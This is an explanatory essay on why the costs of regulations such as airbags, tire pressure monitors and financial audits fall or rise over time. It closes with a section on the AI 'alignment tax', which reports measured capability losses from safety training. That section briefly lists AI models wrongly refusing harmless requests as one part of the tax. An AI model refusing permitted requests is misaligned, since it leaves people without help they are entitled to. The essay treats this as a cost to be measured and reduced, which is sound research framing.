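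Evans, a traffic safety researcher, concluded that airbags were not worth their cost. He estimated that driver airbags prevented $1.6 billion of harm in the United States in 2003 but cost buyers about $3 billion a year, plus $460 million to replace those that had deployed. He estimated that replacing deployed passenger airbags alone cost $470 million, more than the $340 million of harm that passenger airbags prevented. Replacement costs do not appear in the price of a new car or in a teardown estimate. Evans assumed that replacing a driver airbag cost $1,000 and replacing a passenger airbag cost $1,200, several times what the original parts add to the price of a car.

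His result for driver airbags depends heavily on two assumptions. He counted each death as a loss of just under $1 million, mostly lost work at home and in the workplace. If he had used three times that value, the benefits would have exceeded the costs for driver airbags but not for passenger airbags. He also assumed that airbags slightly increase the risk of minor and moderate injuries. He acknowledged that if they instead reduced all injuries by 10 percent, the costs and benefits of driver airbags would probably be similar. His purchase price of $410 for a pair was higher than the estimate from the Taurus teardown, but using the lower figure would not change his conclusion.

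Besides costing money, early airbags killed some people. By the end of 2002, NHTSA had confirmed 230 deaths caused by airbags in crashes that would not otherwise have been life-threatening. Most of the victims were children, and 77 were drivers, many of them short women. Evans points out that this count is a minimum, because in a severe crash nobody can tell whether the airbag killed someone who would otherwise have survived. NHTSA also estimated that airbags had saved 12,776 people by August 2003.

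NHTSA responded in 1997 by relaxing its crash test so that carmakers could install less forceful airbags. From 1998 it let people who had to carry someone at high risk in the front seat buy a switch to turn an airbag off. Between September 2003 and September 2006 it phased in a requirement for airbags that stay off or inflate gently when a small child is in the seat. The last of the three teardown studies came out before that phase-in, so its figures do not include the full cost of making airbags safe for children.

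## Why does the price of a required feature fall?

Airbags became cheaper because companies made more of them each year, learned from making them, redesigned them and pressed their suppliers to charge less. Requiring a feature in every new car raises output quickly, but it does not guarantee a better design.

### Scale, learning, redesign and competition

Economies of scale depend on how many units a company makes each year, while learning depends on how many it has made in total. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 seat belt buckles a year for ten years, and a buckle costs less to make in the tenth year than in the first. Economies of scale can't explain the drop because annual output didn't change. Workers may have become faster, or managers may have found ways to waste less steel. If the factory then makes 400,000 buckles a year on the same machines, the cost per buckle falls again because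 the cost of the machines is spread over more buckles. That saving disappears if output drops back to 100,000, but most of the saving from learning remains.

Redesign can lower a feature's cost even when output hardly changes. In 1990, 85 percent of airbag systems relied on electromechanical crash sensors, usually three or four per system. By 1998, according to Abeles and colleagues, half of all systems used a single electronic sensor. Teardown figures collected by Simons show that antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, added 35 pounds to a vehicle around 1990 but only 11 pounds around 2005. Engineers may discover a better design by making the old one or borrow it from another industry.

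Competition among suppliers can lower the price of a part even if its cost stays the same. Autoliv, which had 29 percent of the world airbag market, said in its annual report for 2000 that it expected prices to keep falling because of carmakers' purchasing power. The US government's index of airbag producers' prices fell about 8 percent in the roughly three years after December 1999, when every new car already had airbags. Abeles and colleagues doubt that rising production explains this drop. They suggest that carmakers pressed their suppliers for lower prices as the economy weakened, although learning and better designs may also have contributed. A teardown study would not detect the effect of this pressure, because it estimates the cost of parts and labor and then adds a standard markup.

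Car prices are an even poorer guide to what a feature costs. Abeles and colleagues compared the list prices of car models from 1988 to 1998. In the year a driver airbag became standard on a model, the model's price rose by an average of $861 in 2002 dollars, $255 more than in years when neither airbags nor antilock brakes became standard. The difference was $7 for cars under $15,000 and $474 for cars between $15,000 and $25,000. The samples were too small for these differences to be statistically significant, but the differences fit the researchers' view that carmakers recover the cost of safety equipment mainly from models that are in demand or have high profit margins.

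### How a learning curve works

In a 1936 study of airplane production, Wright found that cost fell in a regular way as the total number of planes grew. Researchers later found similar patterns across whole industries, and they still use his formula. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard*, for example, applies it to parts such as magnets that a fusion industry might make in large numbers, as *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) explains. The formula is

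C(x) = C₁ · x^b

where x is the total number of units made so far, C(x) is the cost of the latest unit, C₁ is the cost of the first one, and b is a negative number that sets how fast the cost falls. Each time x doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^b, which is the progress rate. A progress rate of 0.93 means that each doubling cuts the cost by 7 percent, and corresponds to a b of about −0.105.

Simons works through the example of head protection in the upper part of a car's interior. In 2019 dollars, it cost $16.62 per car in 2001, when carmakers had sold about 18 million vehicles with it. By 2019 they had sold 306 million, or 17 times as many. At a progress rate of 0.93, the cost in 2019 would be

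$16.62 × 17^(−0.105) ≈ $12.35

Seventeen times as many vehicles is slightly more than four doublings, so about 74 percent of the 2001 cost remains.

The savings come quickly at first because early doublings take little time. The number of vehicles with this protection rose from 3 million to 9.6 million between 1999 and 2000, more than one and a half doublings in a year. The rise from 154 million to 306 million, just under one doubling, took nine years. A feature can therefore become much cheaper soon after its introduction and then hardly change in price, even if the progress rate stays the same.

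The formula is less useful before a product is on sale. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) notes that costs generally do not follow the curve before that point and may even rise. It also describes a version with a second term for research, since research can lower costs as well as production can. If research spending and production grow at different rates, a curve based on production alone may give a poor forecast.

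### How fast did safety features become cheaper?

For five safety features, NHTSA had teardown costs from two periods and a record of how many vehicles had the feature. Simons used these to calculate progress rates. The last column applies each rate to six doublings of total production, such as from 1 million to 64 million.

| Feature | Progress rate | Cost remaining after six doublings |
|---|---|---|
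| Antilock brakes | 0.87 | 43% |
| Adjustable head restraints | 0.91 | 57% |
| Driver airbags | 0.93 | 65% |
| Dual brake cylinders | 0.95 | 74% |
| Lap and shoulder belts | 0.96 | 78% |

Simons gives the average rate as 0.93, although the rounded rates in the table average 0.924. He uses 0.93 for most features that have no rate of their own. Small differences in the rate matter after many doublings. A feature that starts at $1,000 would cost about $650 after six doublings at a rate of 0.93, but about $430 at 0.87.

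The rates also depend on what the analyst counts as the same product. An earlier NHTSA analysis gave antilock brakes a rate of 0.895 because it counted only systems that controlled all four wheels. Simons also counted the simpler rear-wheel systems, which many trucks had in the early 1990s. Including them raised the early production total, so the same fall in cost took fewer doublings of production, and the calculated saving per doubling was larger.

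The sample of five features may also overstate how reliably costs fall. NHTSA had comparable figures for a sixth feature, the energy-absorbing steering column, which became slightly more expensive. Simons left it out because the technology had changed dramatically. That concern is reasonable, but Simons kept antilock brakes even though they lost more than two-thirds of their weight. Including the steering column at a rate of about 1.00 would raise the average to roughly 0.94. One type of rear lap belt also became more expensive, although that finding is based on only a few models.

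Abeles and colleagues estimated a faster decline for a pair of front airbags. They fitted three curves, for low, middle and high cost estimates, with values of b between −0.196 and −0.209. These values correspond to progress rates of about 0.87. After six doublings, 42 to 44 percent of the cost would remain, compared with 65 percent at Simons's rate for driver airbags.

Simons's rate is probably the better guide to how airbag costs fell over time. Abeles and colleagues had few data points and offered their curves "for illustration only". Their cost for the first pair of airbags, between $8,156 and $13,688 in 2002 dollars, is extrapolated from the fitted curves rather than taken from recorded prices. The fit also appears to mix annual production with cumulative production, because the cost estimates are for production runs of different sizes.

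The two estimates for the Ford Tempo's airbag were $1,233 at 25,000 cars a year and $391 at 350,000. The whole difference comes from economies of scale, but an analyst who treated the estimates as two points on a learning curve would calculate a progress rate of about 0.74.

Simons's rates also reflect more than learning. *What Does All That Safety Technology on Your Vehicle Really Cost?* (Blincoe, 2018), a presentation on an earlier version of the cost estimates, attributed the agency's curve to both knowledge gained in production and economies of scale. Outside inventions can also affect the curve. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) cites the economist William Nordhaus's argument that estimates of learning are generally too high when they ignore innovation from elsewhere. For instance, if electronic sensors become cheaper because other industries buy them, an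 analyst who looks only at airbag production will attribute the saving to learning by airbag makers.

### Costs that NHTSA assumed would fall

Some safety standards, such as those for roof strength and fuel leaks in a crash, require a carmaker to design and test the structure of each model rather than add a mass-produced part. Engineers may get better at this work, but making more cars does little to lower the cost. Simons therefore gave these two standards a progress rate of 0.98, which would leave 89 percent of the cost after six doublings. He chose this rate by judgment, not from observed costs.

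Rear cameras do have standard parts, but most of their apparent fall in price is also an assumption. A 2014 NHTSA rule led carmakers to put a camera and screen in every new light vehicle by May 2018. Simons estimates that a system cost $186 in 2010 and $132 in 2019, both in 2019 dollars. The 2010 figure comes from a teardown study. Simons calculated the 2019 figure from it by assuming that the cost fell 7% each time cumulative production doubled (a progress rate of 0.93). Production doubled four to five times, from about 4 million vehicles to more than 100 million.

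The result depends heavily on the learning rate. A camera system would have cost about $98 in 2019 at the rate for antilock brakes, and about $170 at the rate for roof strength. The yearly figures can't be used as evidence that cameras followed a learning curve, because Simons used a learning curve to produce them.

Cameras also cost less in cars that already had a navigation screen, at about $61, or about a third of the cost of a complete system. In 2011, the last model year before Simons starts attributing cameras to the rule, 11 percent of cars and 23 percent of light trucks had navigation systems. He attributes those screens to the carmakers rather than the rule, but assumes that without the rule their share would have stayed at those levels. If more vehicles would have gained screens anyway, the rule cost less than he estimates.

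### Does a mandate make a feature cheaper?

A mandate can make a feature cheaper by increasing production, even if the percentage saved with each doubling of total production stays the same. In an invented example, companies have made 1 million units of a new safety feature, which now costs $200 each. The progress rate is 0.93, and all savings come from making more units. Companies would make another 1 million units a year without a mandate and 9 million a year with one.

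| After seven years | No rule | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total units made | 8 million | 64 million |
| Doublings | 3 | 6 |
| Cost per unit | $161 | $129 |

The cost falls by $71 with the rule, but it would have fallen by $39 without it, so the rule accounts for only $32. Crediting the rule with the whole fall would make its effect seem more than twice as large as it is. A rule lowers the cost more for a feature that few people would buy voluntarily than for one that was already becoming popular.

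Antilock brakes show that a feature can become much cheaper without a mandate. Carmakers began to offer them in the mid-1980s. NHTSA considered requiring them on cars and light trucks but deferred this indefinitely in 1996, after studies failed to show significant net benefits. By the 2007 model year, 77 percent of new cars had them. They became practically unavoidable only after that, when NHTSA began to require electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids and uses many of the same parts.

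Most of the measured fall in cost had already happened. In 2019 dollars, antilock brakes cost $849 on vehicles from around 1990, $754 a few years later and $473 around 2005. They also became cheaper faster than driver airbags, with a progress rate of 0.87 compared with 0.93. This suggests that higher production lowers costs whether a rule or buyer demand drives it. But the two products are quite different, so the comparison does not show how quickly either would have become cheaper under the other's conditions.

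Production may not be the main cause. The three estimates for antilock brakes imply that they got cheaper by roughly 3 percent a year in the early 1990s and 4 percent a year after that. A steady yearly decline fits these estimates at least as well as a learning curve does, although the middle one comes from only three vehicles. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) explains why the two patterns are hard to tell apart. If total production grows by the same percentage every year, it doubles at regular intervals, so a cost that falls with each doubling also falls steadily over time. The paper also notes that high production may be a sign of a profitable market, which attracts more effort to improve the product.

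An assured market could also encourage companies to invest. Abeles and colleagues credit regulation with part of the progress on airbag inflators, because suppliers knew that carmakers would have to buy them. Without a rule, a carmaker can drop a feature to save money, as GM did with antilock brakes on some models. But the antilock brake figures show that suppliers can make large improvements without that assurance.

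To test whether a rule makes the cost fall faster, researchers need several measured costs from before the rule and several from after it. They also need to choose whether to plot cost against time or against total production. In the invented example, cost falls faster over time once the rule takes effect, but each doubling of total production still cuts it by 7 percent. A graph of cost against total production would therefore not show the rule's effect, even though the rule caused almost half of the fall by making the doublings happen sooner.

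The same choice affects research on appliances. The 2009 study by Dale and colleagues counted savings from larger production runs separately from the effect of efficiency standards. If a standard caused the larger runs, the study would understate how much the standard lowered costs. The appliance study that Morgenstern summarized may instead credit standards with savings that would have happened anyway.

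The unexpected improvement in power-plant scrubbers came after Congress passed the sulfur dioxide law, but the timing alone does not show that the law caused it. We would need to know how quickly scrubbers were improving before 1990 and whether the pace changed afterward. NHTSA's figures for safety features don't settle the question either, because the three teardown estimates for antilock brakes all predate the stability control rule and the later costs were calculated from the learning curve.

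### Why safety equipment still costs more per car

Individual features became cheaper, but cars gained more of them. Simons estimates that equipment linked to federal safety standards added $352 to the average car in 1968 and $2,428 in 2019, both in 2019 dollars. The 2019 figure was about 9 percent of the average price of a new car. These were the largest items:

| Equipment on the average 2019 car | Added cost | Part attributed to rules |
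|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes | $402 | $93 |
| Front airbags | $365 | $365 |
| Side airbags and window curtains | $274 | $200 |
| Seat belts | $206 | $80 |
| Tire pressure monitors | $156 | $152 |
| Side structure and padding | $145 | $128 |
| Rear cameras | $123 | $109 |
| Electronic stability control | $103 | $82 |
| Everything else | $655 | $396 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | $2,428 | $1,604 |

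The total fell in periods when companies added few new features. It dropped from $607 in 1976 to $552 in 1985, partly because cars became smaller and partly because Simons assumes companies kept learning. Antilock brakes and airbags then spread quickly, and the total rose from $708 in 1989 to $1,548 in 1995.

The cost of safety features in the average car rose by another $880 between 1995 and 2019. Seven additions that spread after 1995 added $842 to the average 2019 car: side airbags, tire pressure monitors, rear cameras, stability control, stronger roofs, better protection against fuel leaks, and measures to keep people from being thrown from the car. Older features also reached more cars. Each antilock brake system became cheaper, but the average cost per car rose from $339 in 1995 to $402 in 2019 because by then every new car had one.

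Rules caused only part of the $2,428. Simons counts a feature as voluntary to the extent that carmakers were installing it before NHTSA formally proposed a rule. He assumes the voluntary share would have stayed the same in every later year, which probably overstates what the rules cost when a feature was already spreading. For example, he attributes the full cost of front airbags to the rules because almost no cars had them when NHTSA made its proposal in 1983, but by the early 1990s many buyers wanted them.

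Other choices make the total too low. Simons leaves out changes to a car's frame that help it pass frontal crash tests, because engineers can't easily separate them from changes made to save weight or money. He also leaves out the one-time cost of redesigning controls and displays.

The purchase price does not include fuel either. Safety equipment added 239 pounds to the average 2019 car, and Simons does not apply a learning curve to weight. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) included the fuel needed to carry that weight. They put the total cost for cars and light trucks from 1968 to 2019 at more than $1 trillion and attributed 56 percent of it to the rules. They valued the benefits at $17.3 trillion, including the quality of life that people would otherwise have lost through death and injury.

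## When did rules cost more than predicted?

Tire pressure monitors, which added $156 to the average 2019 car, seem to have cost far more than NHTSA expected. In 2005 the agency forecast a cost of up to $1,479 million a year, after subtracting savings such as lower fuel use. Mulholland's retrospective estimate, in *Don't TREAD on Anyone* (2025), is up to $2,813 million. Companies also spent much more on checking their financial controls than the government had forecast, and nuclear power plants cost utilities about three times what they had planned.

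### Tire pressure monitors

A tire pressure monitor lights a warning on the dashboard when a tire is at least 25 percent below its recommended pressure. Congress called for such a warning in 2000, after Firestone tires failed on Ford Explorers and caused fatal rollovers. Most carmakers responded with direct systems, which have a battery-powered sensor and a radio transmitter in each wheel. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis Tire Pressure Monitoring System* (2005) contains NHTSA's forecast for a direct system with a simple warning light. These are the upper ends of the two estimates, in millions of 2001 dollars, for 17 million new vehicles a year:

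| | NHTSA's forecast | Mulholland's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 1,123 | 2,129 | 1,006 |
| Replacement sensors and batteries | 689 | 1,016 | 327 |
| Time and fees for refilling tires | 114 | 114 | 0 |
| Savings on fuel, tires and crash damage | −447 | −447 | 0 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 1,479 | 2,813 | 1,334 |

Equipment accounts for three-quarters of the gap and maintenance for the rest. Mulholland reused NHTSA's figures for refilling and savings, so the comparison does not show whether those figures were accurate.

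NHTSA expected the equipment to cost $66 per vehicle. Mulholland used $125, from an earlier edition of Simons's report. In the newer edition, Simons describes teardowns of six direct systems from the 2008 model year. The systems cost between $121 and $285 in 2019 dollars. Even the cheapest would have cost about $85 in 2001 dollars, so NHTSA's forecast for direct systems was probably too low.

But the average system may have cost more than it needed to under the rule. Simons attributes most of the cost variation among the six systems to their dashboard displays. Some displays show the pressure in each tire, although the rule requires only a warning light. The extra cost of a display that a carmaker adds to please buyers is not a compliance cost. If every vehicle had the $85 system, the equipment gap would shrink from about $1,000 million to about $320 million.

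Maintenance costs are harder to judge. NHTSA assumed that sensor batteries would last about eight years and that a new sensor would cost $22.50 before installation, or $90 for a set of four. Mulholland used $49 per sensor, the median price at an online tire retailer in 2018. Kindelberger (2024), in *NHTSA Tire-Related Surveys*, reports that repair shops charged about $400 in 2016 dollars for four new sensors, including labor. That is roughly $295 in 2001 dollars, more than three times NHTSA's figure for the sensors alone.

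Both annual totals also depend on how many owners replace the sensors. Kindelberger found a malfunction warning in 13.9 percent of vehicles 11 to 13 years old. Many drivers with a malfunction did not plan to repair it or were unsure, and fewer than 2 percent of drivers said they would pay more than $300 for a repair. The other old vehicles presumably had new sensors or original ones that still worked, since estimates of battery life range from 6 to 12 years. If many owners never bought new sensors, total maintenance spending could be close to NHTSA's forecast even though each repair cost much more, but those owners would be driving without a working monitor.

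Carmakers also found a cheaper way to comply. Indirect systems detect a soft tire from the wheel speeds that antilock brakes already measure. Early systems could not tell when all four tires lost air together, and in 2003 a federal court struck down a version of the rule that would have allowed them. NHTSA wrote the final rule as a performance standard and predicted that indirect systems might eventually meet it, although Mulholland argues that the court's decision led the rule to require direct sensors. Audi certified an indirect system in 2009. A teardown of a 2014 Honda put the added cost at $7 to $13 in 2019 dollars for a car that already had antilock brakes.

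By 2017, 29 percent of new cars and 16 percent of new light trucks had indirect systems. Toyota then went back to direct sensors, and by 2019 the shares had fallen to 10 and 4 percent. The cheaper indirect systems may also be less reliable in practice. Drivers must recalibrate them after adding air, but few know how. In about 9 percent of the vehicles that Kindelberger's surveyors checked, the warning light did not match the measured pressure.

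Fuel savings may have been larger than NHTSA forecast. In a 2012 evaluation, NHTSA estimated that monitors save a typical car 9.32 gallons of fuel in its first eight years and a typical light truck 27.89 gallons. For the mix of vehicles in the forecast, that is about 326 million gallons per model year. At an assumed $2 a gallon in 2001 dollars, the saving would be worth roughly $500 million after discounting at 7 percent a year, about twice the saving NHTSA forecast. Combining this saving with the $85 system gives a total of about $1,890 million. That is still 27 percent above NHTSA's forecast, compared with 90 percent for Mulholland's estimate.

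Earlier versions of the forecast left out maintenance. In a draft assessment, NHTSA put the net cost of the stricter of two options at $369 million a year, counting only equipment, fuel and tire wear. The 2005 analysis added sensor replacement but did not estimate the cost of sensors that mechanics break while changing tires. GAO reported the cost of compliance as $823 million to $1,188 million a year, which matches NHTSA's figures for equipment alone, so readers of that summary might not see the maintenance cost.

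### Audits of financial controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires public companies to assess their financial controls every year. These controls are safeguards such as having a second person approve each payment. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test the controls.

In June 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission forecast an average cost of about $91,000 a year per company, or $1.24 billion in total. It based the forecast on expected hours of paperwork and left out auditors' fees for testing controls. *Three Myths about Federal Regulation* argues that regulatory costs are underestimated partly because people often think of them as mainly clerical.

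Early surveys found much higher costs. In March 2005 Financial Executives International, an association of corporate finance officers, reported that 217 companies had spent an average of $4.36 million in the first year. That consisted of $1.34 million in internal costs, $1.72 million for consultants, software and other outside help, and $1.30 million in auditors' fees.

The survey average is 48 times the SEC's forecast, but it includes auditors' fees, which the forecast left out. Without them, the ratio is about 34. The surveyed companies had average revenue of $5 billion, while most of the more than 13,000 companies in the forecast were far smaller. The first year also included setup work that companies would not have to repeat. Even so, the forecast was almost certainly too low. If about 400 companies had each spent the survey average, excluding auditors' fees, their costs alone would have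 reached the $1.24 billion forecast for all the companies.

Costs then fell as companies gained experience. The association's later surveys put the average at $3.8 million in the second year and $2.9 million in the third, about a third below the first year, though the companies surveyed changed from year to year. In 2007 the SEC told managers to concentrate on the controls most likely to prevent serious errors, and the auditors' regulator adopted a less prescriptive standard. In a 2009 study, the SEC found that the average cost for companies with audited controls had fallen from $2.87 million before these changes to $2.33 million afterward.

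That is a 19 percent drop, but costs had already been falling at about that rate, so we can't tell from the figures how much of it the new guidance caused. Companies can reuse the descriptions of their controls they wrote in the first year, but employees and auditors have to test the controls again every year, which limits how far costs can fall. Much of this work is nearly as large for a small company as for a medium-sized one. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest public companies from the outside audit of controls.

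### Nuclear power

American nuclear plants are the best-known case of costs that rose as the industry gained experience. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) reports that 75 plants that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original forecasts, even excluding interest. The forecasts covered whole plants, so the overrun does not measure the cost of safety rules.

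Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the causes of rising costs in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*. They found that later plants of a standard design cost more than the first ones. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. In recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

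Costs can't be divided precisely between safety rules and other causes, because rules can also raise soft costs. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, regulators required changes to plants already under construction. If engineers must redesign a pipe that workers have already installed, the utility pays for the new pipe, the extra engineering and the time crews spend waiting. An accountant would record most of that as labor and supervision. But poor management can cause the same delays, so soft costs can't simply be attributed to regulation either.

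Building more nuclear plants did little to lower costs because much of the work was different each time. Many utilities ordered their own versions of a plant, and engineers had to adapt each one to its site. Experience from one project was less useful on the next if the crew, the design or the rules had changed. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs fell in South Korea, where a single state-owned utility built similar plants repeatedly. The paper relies on the utility's own figures, but it suggests that costs don't have to rise.

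### Positive train control

Positive train control automatically stops a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. In 2008 Congress required railroads to install it on many main lines by the end of 2015, but they did not finish until December 2020. The Federal Railroad Administration had forecast that it would cost roughly $10 billion to $13 billion over twenty years. The freight railroads' trade association later said its largest members had spent more than $10 billion.

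These figures don't show that the government underestimated the cost. The forecast includes two decades of maintenance and discounts future spending. The association's figure covers mainly development and installation, and it comes from companies that had opposed the deadline. The schedule was clearly too optimistic, but the delay doesn't necessarily mean that the project cost more than forecast.

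### Why these costs did not fall like the cost of airbags

Factories make airbags by the million, so a better design lowers the cost of every later unit. In the cases above, much of the spending went to labor outside a factory. Employees test financial controls every year, and a mechanic has to take a tire off its wheel to replace a pressure sensor. People get faster with practice, but the work has to be repeated, and wages may rise in the meantime.

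Site-specific engineering has a similar problem, because engineers must repeat part of it for each project. Changing requirements make this worse, since a company may have to redo work it has already paid for. Forecasts can also omit a whole category of cost, as the SEC's did with auditors' fees. Later learning makes up for such an omission only if the other costs fall by more than the missing amount.

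These conditions don't always lead to underestimates. Power plant scrubbers are also large equipment that engineers must fit to a site, but they worked better and cost less per ton of sulfur dioxide removed than forecasters had expected. The cases above are well known because their costs were so high, so they don't show how often underestimates happen, though they help explain how.

### Costs that forecasts leave out

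Harrington and colleagues describe a 1996 study of five hazardous waste rules by the economists Art Fraas and Randall Lutter. For three of the rules, EPA's cost forecasts left out the handling of items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps, because the agency lacked data and wasn't sure whether the rules would cover these items. Officials later decided that they did. EPA then exempted the items in another rule, which it expected to save $200 million.

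Fraas and Lutter inferred that the original forecasts should have included that $200 million. That is reasonable, but the figure is itself a forecast of savings, not a measurement of what firms spent before the exemption.

Programs can also grow well beyond their original purpose. According to Harrington and colleagues, people who believe that governments underestimate regulatory costs often have such programs in mind, while people who believe the opposite prefer to look at single rules. The usual example is Superfund, the American program for cleaning up toxic waste sites. Critics say Congress designed it for Love Canal, a contaminated neighborhood in New York State, and a few other large sites, but it became far larger. Both views of regulatory costs could be right, because an agency might overestimate the cost of cleaning each site and still underestimate the cost of the program if it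 did not foresee how many sites there would be.

Compliance forecasts also leave out most effects on the rest of the economy. In models from 1990, the long-run social cost of regulation as a whole was 30 to 50 percent higher than direct spending, but that percentage may not apply to a single rule.

If it did apply, a forecast could be too high for compliance cost and too low for social cost. For example, if an agency forecast $100 million and firms spent $80 million, the social cost would be $104 million to $120 million.

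### Why public projects run over budget

Harrington and colleagues find it a little surprising that so many people expect regulators to overestimate costs, because governments are notorious for underestimating the cost of their own projects. They review several explanations for these low estimates, including that some are deliberate. Robert Moses, who directed public works in New York from the 1920s to the 1960s, is said to have routinely given legislators low figures to win quick approval. Once construction had begun, he raised the estimate, usually several-fold, and asked for more money. By then the legislators were committed and too embarrassed to admit their mistake.

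Companies can also knowingly keep a forecast that began as an honest mistake. French engineers underestimated the cost of a canal across Panama in the 1880s because their experience at Suez had misled them. When the difficulties became clear, the company's leaders refused to revise the figures because they feared that its share price would collapse.

Funding rules can encourage low estimates too. In a 1992 study of rail projects in eight American cities, Pickrell found that local officials had greatly overestimated ridership and underestimated costs. He blamed federal subsidies that favored expensive rail lines over buses. The government also long used defense contracts that reimbursed a company's costs and added a fixed fee, which gave the company little reason to save money.

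Costs can also rise without bad incentives. Congress often changes the defense budget, so a factory that planned to build 20 aircraft a year might build 10 in one year and 30 in the next. The average is the same, but the company pays for idle workers in the first year and overtime in the second.

Planners can underestimate a project's cost even when their estimates are unbiased, if they choose the design with the lowest estimate. Suppose they are considering three designs for a bridge. Each would cost $10 million, but each estimate is equally likely to be $2 million too high or $2 million too low. The lowest estimate is $8 million unless all three are too high. On average it is $8.5 million, so if the planners use it as the budget, the bridge costs about 18 percent more than the average budget. If the errors are $4 million instead, the average budget is $7 million and the overrun is about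 43 percent.

Under a flexible rule, firms also choose the cheapest of several methods, but forecasts then tend to be too high. This is because a firm that has learned what each method costs lowers its actual spending by picking the cheapest. Planners who have only estimates often pick a design whose cost they have underestimated.

Harrington and colleagues expect underestimates to be more common when a regulatory program is also a public investment, such as a Superfund cleanup or a subsidized sewage plant. The evidence is mixed. Most of the sewage plant forecasts that Morgenstern summarized were too high, although the cost data were weak. Haveman's 1972 study also found that forecasts for federal water projects tended to be too high, mainly because of conceptual errors and poor forecasts of conditions such as stream flow.

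None of this fully explains why new technology seems to lower the cost of regulation but rarely brings a public project in under budget. Part of the reason may be that a power company can switch to cheaper coal as soon as it finds some, while a city that has signed a contract for a tunnel can't easily build a bus lane instead. And if a new drilling machine saves $50 million, the city and its contractors may spend the money on another station.

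## How large is the alignment tax, and has it fallen?

Some parts of the alignment tax resemble the cost of airbags, because a developer pays for a design once and then uses it in every copy of a model. Other parts resemble the cost of auditing financial controls, because people have to repeat the work for each new model. No single figure covers them all, but researchers have measured several parts, and at least one has fallen a lot.

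The idea of an alignment tax predates attempts to measure it. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, published the essay *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with describing two ways to deal with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by making alignment methods cheaper or more compatible with the best AI systems. In a similar entry on the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara describe one extreme where the tax is zero, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and another where alignment destroys all of a system's performance, so it is impossible in practice. They expect the actual tax to be somewhere in between.

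### What the tax consists of

The tax has at least five parts, and each needs its own baseline:

| Part of the tax | What to compare | How well can it be measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost capability | The same model's test scores before and after safety training | Well, for the skills tested |
| Extra computing per query | Computing for the same traffic with and without safeguards | Well, by the company that runs the model |
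| Wrongly refused requests | Refusals of harmless requests with and without safeguards | Fairly well, but the result depends on the requests |
| Research and testing labor | Staff time with and without alignment work | Poorly, because the work overlaps with product development |
| Delay | The actual release date and the date without safety work | Poorly, because nobody observes the second date |

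These parts have different units, so they don't add up to one number. A developer can also reduce one by increasing another. For example, a filter that uses less computing may block more harmless questions. A low figure for one part therefore doesn't show that the whole tax is low.

### Early measurements

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described the tax as the possibility that aligned models are weaker than unaligned ones. The team at Anthropic wrote 14 conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, then compared models' scores on each task with and without these conversations as a prompt. On two tests of writing Python code, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) did noticeably better. On a language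 test called Lambada, models of all sizes scored slightly lower with the prompt. The team warned that stronger interventions could still weaken models.

The prompt also took up space and computation, which test scores don't measure. It was 4,600 words long, probably about three-quarters of the text the models could handle at once, and they had to process it with every query. The team therefore trained models to behave as if the prompt were there, which replaced the extra computation on each query with one-time training. Little was lost, since people who compared the two versions preferred the one with the real prompt only about 53 percent of the time.

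Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found a clearer loss. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on people's rankings of different answers. The InstructGPT models followed instructions better, but at first they did worse than GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation. The researchers then mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. This recovered much of the lost performance, and they describe the remaining losses as minimal.

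The extra training used less than 2 percent as much computing as GPT-3's original training. That figure doesn't include the work of the people who ranked the answers.

InstructGPT may not have had an alignment tax at all. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that the new models had become the default for the company's customers. A company that wanted to sell a useful product would probably have done much of this training anyway. Counting all of it as an alignment cost would therefore overstate the tax, just as counting airbags that buyers already wanted would overstate the cost of a rule requiring them.

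### Safety training and reasoning models

Recent studies have looked for an alignment tax in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Most train a model to refuse harmful requests and then test whether it has become worse at math, science or programming.

The results vary enormously. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found large losses. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found that different training examples could avoid most of the loss. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reported almost none. The scores here are average percentages of correct answers. Each study used its own set of tests, so only scores from the same study are comparable:

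| Study | Model | Safety training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Longer reasoning, then refusal | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Short refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Short refusals, reworded by the model | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAVeR² | 65.5 | 64.8 |
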